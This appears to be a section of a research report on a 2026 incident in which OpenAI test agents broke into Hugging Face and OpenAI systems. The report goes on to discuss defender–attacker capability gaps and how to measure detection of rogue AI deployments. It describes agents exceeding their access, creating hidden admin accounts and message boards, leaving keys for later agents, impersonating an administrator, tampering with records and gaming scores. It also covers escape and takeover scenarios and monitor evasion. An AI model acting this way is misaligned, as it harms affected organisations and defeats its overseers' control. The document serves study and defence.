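The two companies also took several days to realise that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. The companies did not compare notes until 20 July, when they found that Hugging Face had already replaced the credentials OpenAI's agents had collected. Bono's argument for sharing warnings fits this case, since each company had evidence the other lacked.

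### OpenAI's own systems and other late discoveries

While Hugging Face was recovering, agents were still active inside OpenAI. On 13 July, they stole a key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials for the package server. On 19 July, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and reached passwords and other secrets stored in the cloud. An alarm about unusual requests led staff to stop the ExploitGym tests. Over the following hours, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

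On the same day, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key and the tools for using it where earlier agents had left them, and used them to restore administrator access. None of the earlier agents had to be running for this to happen. This matters more for the future than the number of accounts, because METR's levels of resistance are about whether a deployment could survive, but access can outlast every agent that obtained it. Defenders who shut down a rogue agent therefore also have to find whatever it left behind.

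iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told. OpenAI had stronger models than Hugging Face, far more computing power, and complete access to the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face cut the attackers off about two days after they got into its servers, while OpenAI took 11 days to detect activity on its own machines.

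This failure is a problem with the resource ratio, which should count only the resources defenders are actually using. By that measure, OpenAI's advantage over its own agents was small for most of July. The restraint factor doesn't cover the failure, since no law or policy stopped OpenAI from running its monitors.

It took even longer to discover a break-in at an Australian government website. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline from press and company accounts:

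- OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks later, while it was reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack.
- It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.
- The agency that runs Medicare read the email the next day and told the country's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September.
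- It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before it gave agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the government was slow too. The agency asked its first question 12 days after the warning arrived, which would have given an AI trying to spread plenty of time to move on.

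OpenAI found more cases as it went back through its records. In September it published six under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it added four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of these "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). These late discoveries are partly reassuring, because the agents left enough evidence for someone to find eventually. They also mean that any count of known incidents is probably too low.

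OpenAI has since changed the rules that caused some of the delay. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It also expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases.

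### Three readings of the attack

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, thinks it was much more severe than any misalignment incident made public before it. Six months earlier, a typical case was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. Cotra feels that the attack was more than halfway from that kind of case to a full AI takeover carried out through the AI company itself. In late August 2026, she thought frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside a company within about six months.

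In her scenario, the rogue agents then weaken the monitoring and draw in newer models as the company trains them. Staff hand over more and more of their work, until the rogue agents control the company and the design of later AIs. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on those AIs too. Cotra also worries that people may not get another warning this clear, because later agents could hide better and companies could suppress the symptoms without fixing the cause.

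"Halfway" here is a judgement about how the agents behaved, including how many cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how willing they were to deceive. It doesn't measure how much of a takeover they could carry out. These agents couldn't keep themselves running for a week, and nothing they did brought them closer to running a power station. The early part of the scenario has better support. On 19 July, agents running on one model picked up keys that agents running on another had left, which is a small, unplanned version of a rogue deployment passing to a newer model.

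Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose risks people can manage one by one, draw nearly the opposite lesson. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they point out that the behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. They see this as evidence that dangerous abilities arrive gradually enough for society to react. They don't think rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would rather invest in defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. They are cautiously optimistic that methods for controlling agents can keep up with the agents' abilities if companies and governments pay for them.

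The harm was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it distributes, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The agents' goal had a lot to do with this. They had administrator-level access to parts of a platform that many AI developers rely on, and they used it to look for clues about a test. Agents with the same skills and a different goal could have done far more damage.

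Kapoor and Narayanan also summarise the view of many cybersecurity practitioners, who blame the attack on companies that neglected basic precautions and don't see it as a new milestone in what AI can do. Good evidence supports this view. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared one set of credentials for the package server, the monitors were off, and the staff on call let the test continue after an alarm led them to the message board. The tests also ran without the instructions and software that OpenAI's products use to restrict agents. When OpenAI added these afterwards, they could reduce agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

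The practitioners' account better explains why the attack happened at OpenAI in July than how it succeeded. Agents found and combined several flaws that neither the package server's developer nor Hugging Face had known about, so ordinary good practice wouldn't have blocked every step. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented this attack, but they don't think controlling more capable agents is a solved problem. They admit that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

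Both admissions matter for the claim that the limits on a rogue AI will rise as the state of the art advances, because that claim requires defenders to use what they have. Here, a company with every advantage failed to do so after being warned at least twice.

Cotra disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan largely about how well the agents can hide. They take the agents' clumsiness as a sign of what agents can do, while Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer. The attack can't settle this, because the agents had almost no reason to hide from people. METR's spring assessment is better evidence and favours Kapoor and Narayanan, since models that can't tell a good evasion strategy from a bad one are unlikely to choose well. But METR tested the models of February and March, and by July agents were tampering with their records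 in ways that investigators couldn't be sure of detecting. The cases people hear about also tend to involve agents that hide badly.

Agents may also gain a motive to evade people without anyone giving them long-term ambitions. In July, an agent trying to pass a test had to get past a scorer. OpenAI now monitors its tests and stops the ones that look dangerous, so an agent with the same aim has a reason to get past the monitors and the people behind them. If training rewards the agents that succeed, they will get practice at hiding from people, which the agents in the attack never had.

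## How large the gap is now and how fast it could widen

The capability gap between a rogue AI and its opponents differs from one opponent to another. The AI might be the strongest model in the world, running inside the company that built it. Its opponents could include that company, a bank that pays to use a public model, and a volunteer who maintains free software and has never used AI to check it.

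### Models that anyone can run

The gap is easiest to measure for defenders who use open-weight models. They avoid the safety filters that blocked Hugging Face's requests in July, but they give up some ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a public closed model (one that people can use only through its developer) first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out in early November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American one, was 177 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it depends partly on the date of measurement.

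The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two recent ranges overlap and come from different tests, so it isn't clear whether open models are still catching up.

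The size of the gap depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are unpublished. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model would handle an attack it has never seen.

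A model that is only months behind on average can also fail completely at the hardest step. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model, with the leading closed models in July 2026. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which makes the comparison fair for a rogue AI that might have bypassed its own.

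These tests measure skill at attacking, and defenders can sometimes manage with less, as the experiments on well-divided networks showed. But a defender whose model cannot build an attack may struggle to tell which flaws need urgent repair.

### Models that only their developers can run

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, but some results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs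 for hundreds of other problems.

Not every internal model is so far ahead. In August 2026, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos earlier in the year.

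Any private lead adds to the open-weight lag. If a company's best internal model is five months ahead of the best public one, a defender using Kimi K3.1 Pro is about eight months behind it, not three. Outsiders don't know how long the private lead really is, but they need to, because nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model.

Developers sometimes give chosen defenders a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. OpenAI also limited the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). About five months after Mythos Preview's release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*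 (2026) that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities to build complete attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their view of the model's safeguards deserves some caution.

For those few months, the chosen defenders have a better model than an attacker who relies on open weights. But they have no such advantage over a rogue AI inside the developer, which may be the same model or a stronger one.

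Defenders can also suddenly lose access to a closed model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning. A defender who depended on those models would have had to switch to an older one, even during an attack.

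### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

As the earlier comparison of six-month leads showed, the gap in ability depends on the rate of progress as well as on the lag. If ability doubles every d months, a model that is t months ahead is better by a factor of

G = 2^(t/d)

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) applies this to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models and that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. The table shows how the gap changes with the lag and the doubling time.

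| Time for ability to double | 3 months behind | 6.5 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.5 months | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 91 | 4,096 |

In the earlier example, defenders had 1,000 times the AI's resources but could use only a tenth of them, so they broke even at a gap of 100 against an AI that had no need to hide. A lag of six and a half months would produce that gap if ability doubled about once a month. None of the measurements here shows progress that fast. But task length isn't the same as G in that example, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how far away the danger is.

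Progress sped up during 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's general index rose by 6 points a year before September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since then. A four-month lag would equal 2 points at the first rate and nearly 5 at the second. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162.5 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. At that rate, about 28 points a year, a four-month lag would equal more than 9 points. Five months is a short period and each score has a margin of error of a few points, so the new rate may not last.

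Raschka's index shows much the same thing. The best public score rose by roughly 14 points in the twelve weeks before September and by about 31 in the next thirteen. A defender three months behind the leader was therefore about twice as many points behind in December as in September, though nobody knows exactly what a one-point difference means.

The lag between open and closed models can shrink or grow. Mozilla estimates a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models, which is shorter than for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems unlikely, and Mozilla describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

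A single model can also widen the gap suddenly. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend in cybersecurity. If a company kept such a model to itself, a defender already six or seven months behind would be more than a year behind. Open-weight developers also learn partly from closed models' answers, so outsiders would probably fall further behind if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models, as some of their employees want.

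### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The lag indicates which model a defender could run, but it can be a poor guide to how much protection that model provides.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix. Some of the rest were probably recent, and maintainers may have repaired others without the ledger showing it. Even so, repairs were far behind discoveries, although the defenders had one of the best models for this work.

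Attackers don't exploit most known software flaws. By mid-November, more than 100,000 flaws had entered the public record in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The average flaw is therefore unlikely to be exploited, and defenders can repair the most dangerous ones first. But at a steady share, doubling the total also doubles the number of exploited flaws, to about 1,400. The share may also reflect how many attacks human criminals have time to develop. A rogue AI with many copies would have more time, and it might target different systems.

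On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws, The Next Web reported. Security researchers had reported the flaws after using OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP. The fixes were urgent because word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before website owners could install them. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

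The defenders found the flaws first, and the feared wave of attacks had not come after five days. But some protected their sites by making them harder to use, which a news organisation can do for a day or two but a hospital often can't. A better model would not have helped much at that stage, because the remaining work was installing a fix on millions of servers with different owners.

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox fixes before users receive the fixed browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 this code and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Opening the wrong web page would have been enough to give the attacker files from the user's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in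 computing. The fastest took 12 hours, while Firefox ships updates once a week. Setting up the experiment cost over $100,000 in total.

The attacks on recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. Closing one flaw may therefore make several planned attacks harder. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the team spent about another $100,000. But GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity, so an attacker can succeed with a weaker model than the defenders could have used, if the defenders' release schedule gives the attacker enough time.

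Many organisations take far longer than a week. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them trailing-edge organisations. They run old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. Some neglect security because human attackers wouldn't bother with them, which used to be a good reason. AI makes such targets worthwhile to attack, and it shortens the time between a flaw becoming known and the first attack on it. The paper argues that catching up with today's best defenders would not make these organisations safe, because the best defenders also need to become faster.

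An escaped AI looking for computers to steal would naturally start with small, weakly defended firms, because it doesn't have to breach the best-defended company in the world to get its first hundred machines. A small firm may be able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, but it still needs hardware to run the model, someone who can judge its advice, and permission to restart the server that handles payroll. Such a firm may therefore face a rogue AI with effectively no AI of its own.

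### How much AI research AI can already do

How quickly the gap widens depends heavily on how much of AI research AI can do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one important part of that research, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. On each of eight open-ended problems, the model being tested decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments so that good programming couldn't hide bad judgement. It compared 20 models with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts.

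The best experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so the model was probably more efficient, but perhaps only slightly. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If general ability sped up in the same way, the gap for defenders who stayed six and a half months behind would grow from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 4.5.

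General ability may not follow. The models' final scores in the same tests kept doubling about every 15 months, and that pace did not increase. Both results can be true if scores rise only slowly as computing power increases. For example, if doubling the computing power raises a score by 5%, a model that scores 5% higher with the same computing power counts as twice as efficient, even though its answer is only slightly better.

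Models do much worse when they have to carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. The test compared their results with those of a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. In that method, an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved none.

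Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their notes show they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method from memory, without crediting the source.

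The test covers only one discovery, and most human researchers would also fail to reproduce a good paper's main idea on demand. But it shows that skill at choosing experiments isn't enough when a model also has to find the idea, build it and notice when it isn't working. If AI makes half of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster.

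According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's evidence on public models shows rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research, but those abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

AI may also speed up ordinary AI research before it speeds up safety research, which often lacks a score that a model can train against. Developers would then get more capable models before they get better ways to make them trustworthy, and defenders would have to choose between a strong model and one they can rely on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With so few pairs,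 60% is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

Forecasters disagree about how long the remaining obstacles will last. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his estimate. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI would speed up its own development and become better than any human expert.

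An important question here is how closely AI research resembles mathematics. A computer can check a proof, so a model gets a clear signal about whether it has succeeded. In the test that Owen and Bye describe, people had to examine every result because the models' own reports were unreliable. That is a reason to expect AI research to lag behind mathematics, though perhaps not by much, since a training method also produces a number that others can check by running it again. Erdil's forecast of a one-in-five chance before 2029 is still little comfort to defenders, because many organisations need longer than that to replace their old software.

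### Improving with few chips or with many

Faster AI research would help a rogue AI only if it could do the research itself or benefit from someone else's. Sherburn treats good experimental judgement as a multiplier on computing power, so a model with excellent judgement but very few chips would still get little research done.

The escaped AI that rents 160 chips for about $1.4 million a year could easily run small experiments. One TasteVal problem allows 40 hours on a single chip, which 160 chips would finish in 15 minutes, and the 3,000 hours in Owen and Bye's test would take them less than a day. Training a new frontier model would be much harder. Google's chips, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, can do as much in 17 minutes as the AI's chips can in a year. Google uses most of them for other things, but even 1% of them would be over 300 times as many as the AI has. To make up for that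 by choosing better experiments, the AI would have to double its efficiency more than eight times. At the current rate that would take about two years, and Google's own AI would be improving during that time.

The AI couldn't use all its chips for research, either. It would need some for its own thinking and some to earn money for rent. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months. An AI that stayed the same size would therefore own a shrinking share of the world's capacity.

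An escaped model that can't improve will therefore eventually lose its lead. If it was level with the best public models when it escaped, open-weight models would match its general ability in about three months and its cyber skills in six or seven. A stronger unreleased model would keep its lead for longer. Once open-weight models caught up, anyone with enough hardware could defend themselves with an equally capable AI, if they had set it up in time.

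The escaped AI could download those open-weight models too. That would save it the cost of training, but the newer models might not share its goals, a problem it would also face in designing a successor. Better agent software is a safer improvement for the AI, because it makes an existing model more useful without changing its goals. A method that made training much cheaper would also help, and the AI could conceivably find one through small experiments. But methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, and the escaped AI would have no large cluster to test them on.

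A hidden AI inside a developer has a much easier time. Its managers may assign it to the research it wants to do, using the company's chips and data. Anthropic's staff already use Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data. If some of that data goes into training later models, a hidden AI doing the same job could influence its successors without running any unauthorised experiments. METR thought an agent could set up only a small amount of unmonitored computing capacity, which limits what a hidden AI could do outside its assigned work but not what it could do within it.

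But the hidden AI can't easily keep the gains to itself. When it improves the company's next model, the company gets a better model to monitor it with, unless the AI has also passed on its goals. It would have to pass them on while colleagues and other models examined the training data and tested the result. It might also have to misreport some experiments. The models in Owen and Bye's test tried something similar, and people caught them only by checking each submission. A company whose AI runs thousands of experiments a week may not have enough people to check them all.

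Defenders outside the company would fall behind even if the hidden AI did nothing to hold them back. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its rivals, and AI then lets it work at twice their speed. After a year, the rivals would need 15 months to reach the point the company has already reached. If ability doubles every 5.5 months at the rivals' pace, the company's lead grows from a factor of about 1.5 to about 6.6. If the company lost control of its AI, regulators, cloud providers and competing companies would face a system that much more capable than their own. The company could narrow the gap by sharing its best models with trusted defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But if one of those models was the rogue AI, sharing it would also give it access to the defenders' systems.

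## Measurements that would show the limits giving way

Test scores measure roughly how far the defenders' models trail the best ones, but not how well the defenders are coping. Counting the rogue AIs they catch is a poor way to judge that, because a rogue AI that hides successfully leaves no record.

### Why a count of caught cases misleads

The number of rogue deployments that defenders catch doesn't show how many they miss. If they catch nine this year and nine next year, there may have been ten attempts each year, with one missed each time. Or attempts may have tripled to 30 in the second year while the share caught fell to 30%, leaving 21 undetected. A falling count is also ambiguous, since the AIs may be behaving better or hiding better.

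Anthropic had to correct a count of this kind in 2026. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth case there in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The scan found the same four cases and no others as serious.

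These cases were probably easy to find. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had little reason to hide. A scan that starts by searching for signs of internet access could also miss an agent that did its damage inside the company's own network.

Public counts leave out even more, because companies don't disclose everything they find straight away. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, reports that incidents at both companies went further than the companies first said. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The agents impersonated its administrator by registering the same name with one Latin letter replaced by a near-identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this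 many months before it became public.

Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose one finds 20 cases, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 60% of the first one's cases, so its 15 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. The defenders know of 23, so about two are missing. This assumes the searches miss cases for unrelated reasons. But an AI that hides well would probably evade both, which would make the estimate too low.

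### Staging attempts with a known total

Defenders can avoid much of this guesswork by staging attempts themselves, because they then know how many there were. If they catch 36 out of 40, their detection rate is 90%. With so few attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%. If the same defenders also caught 18 real rogue deployments, a 90% rate would imply that they missed about two, and the interval gives a range of roughly one to five missed.

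Forty attempts are too few to reveal a gradual decline. A fall from 36 catches to 32 could easily be chance. Defenders would need about 200 attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in detection from 90% to 80%. Even catching all 40 is consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 9%. To be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of attempts, defenders would have to catch about 300 in a row.

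Staged attempts may also be easier to catch than real ones, because people can stage only the methods they have thought of, and a more capable AI may find others. If real attempts are caught half as often as staged ones, the catch rate for them is 45%, and those 18 catches imply 22 misses instead of two.

Using the AI itself as the attacker doesn't fully solve this, because it may recognise the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

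A measured detection rate can also be too low, because a human tester who has studied the monitoring, as David Rein did at Anthropic, may be harder to catch than any current agent. The trend in a detection rate is therefore more reliable than its level, as long as the error stays about the same size. The error will change if each new model is better at recognising tests.

### A measurement for each limit

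Testers can distinguish between the objection and the reply only if they vary the age of the defenders' AI as well as the attacker's. Suppose last year's agent stayed hidden from last year's monitors for 10 hours, and this year's agent stays hidden from the same monitors for 40. Both sides expect that result, but they disagree about how long this year's agent would stay hidden from this year's monitors. A result near 10 hours would favour the reply, and one near 40 would favour the objection.

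| Measurement | Result that favours the objection | Result that favours the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Time until discovery | Lengthens even against up-to-date monitors | Lengthens only against old monitors |
| Resources gained before discovery | Grow even as banks and cloud companies improve their checks | Stay small, or fall when the checks improve |
| Cooperation between separate systems | Agents from different developers keep a shared plan secret | Some agents alert staff or confide in defenders posing as agents |
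| Survival after attempted shutdown | Rises even against well-practised defenders | Falls as defenders practise and update their tools |
| Same exercise with and without the rules | Defenders lose either way | Defenders win either way |
| Defenders using older models | Even the newest models lose | Only models well behind the attacker lose |

Time until discovery depends heavily on who is defending. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ran at the same time at a government services body and a water company. One organisation's staff caught the first malicious program and isolated the infected computers within 20 minutes, and in one case within two. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. CISA's team read the security staff's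 email to check whether anyone had noticed. The team used the same methods on both organisations, so a test at only one would have been very misleading about how well it could hide.

Fast discovery wasn't enough either. The team took over the whole Windows domain (the system that controls accounts and permissions) at both organisations and reached the systems that each considered most sensitive. Testers should therefore record both how long an agent lasted before discovery and what it achieved in that time. This will matter more as agents speed up, since an agent that works ten times faster can do ten times the damage in the same 20 minutes.

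To test whether an AI can gain resources, testers would need a bank and a cloud company to take part, or a convincing imitation of both. METR's money-making test is a useful starting point because the agents made nothing, so any improvement should be obvious. The best warning sign would be the average number of new machines an agent gains from each machine before defenders take that machine away. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If the average is 0.8, a deployment on ten machines shrinks to about one after ten rounds, while at 1.5 it grows to nearly 600. A small improvement in the AI or a small delay by the defenders could therefore turn a shrinking deployment into a growing one.

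In a test of cooperation, the share of agents that alert staff may matter more than the share that join in. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that none of them did would be less than one in a thousand. But agents that run on the same model are far from independent, and nearly all of them may keep quiet. One model carried out most of the July attack, so the attack is weak evidence about cooperation between different developers' systems. A staged version of it could mix models from several companies and include a few human overseers posing as agents.

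A shutdown test should continue for weeks after the defenders think they have finished, and it should count the AI as having survived if a working key remains, even if no agent is running. In July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with a key that earlier agents had left behind. A shutdown test covers only part of a rogue AI's dependence on infrastructure, because an AI that survives every shutdown might still need people to run the power stations. The number of people needed to keep the world's AI running would be a slower indicator of this dependence on people.

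### Testing the rules and the age of the defenders' models

Running the same exercise with and without the defenders' rules could show whether those rules now decide the outcome. If defenders win only without the rules, then changing the rules would change the likely winner. If they win both ways, the gap is still too small for the rules to decide the outcome, and if they lose both ways, it is too large. Suppose defenders win 38 of 40 exercises without the rules and 36 with them. If those figures fall to 36 and 20 a year later, lawmakers should worry, even though the result without the rules has hardly changed.

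Testers could also estimate the restraint factor directly, by reducing the unrestrained defenders' computing power until they do no better than the restrained ones. If that happens at a tenth of their original computing power, the factor is about 0.1. Estimating the hiding factor requires a similar comparison, between what an attacker can do with the monitors switched off and what it can do with them on without triggering them.

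The weak point of such exercises is their artificial delays. An official sitting in the room may approve a request in ten minutes, while the Australian agency took 12 days to ask OpenAI its first question about the Medicare break-in. Testers should take the delays from real incidents. The unrestrained version also has to stay on private networks with the owners' consent, so it can't show how a bank or foreign government would react to defenders who broke the law.

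Testers can then repeat the exercise with defenders' models that are three, six and twelve months older than the attacker's, to find the longest lag at which defenders still usually win. If defenders can tolerate a twelve-month lag in cybersecurity and open-weight models are six or seven months behind, defenders who use those models have five or six months to spare. That margin disappears if the tolerable lag falls to six months.

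The lag that defenders can tolerate may shrink only because capability is growing faster, so a shorter lag doesn't by itself prove the objection right. If defenders can always withstand an attacker four times as capable as they are, their models can be twelve months behind the attacker's when capability doubles every six months, but only six months behind when it doubles every three. The reply would still be correct about the gap, but defenders would have to replace their models twice as often. The objection would have much stronger support if defenders began losing with models as new as the attacker's, despite having far more computing power.

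### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

No company has published a full set of measurements like these. The nearest substitute is a company's own assessment with an outside review, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has had several such reviews. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes or may change suddenly with scale, and that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

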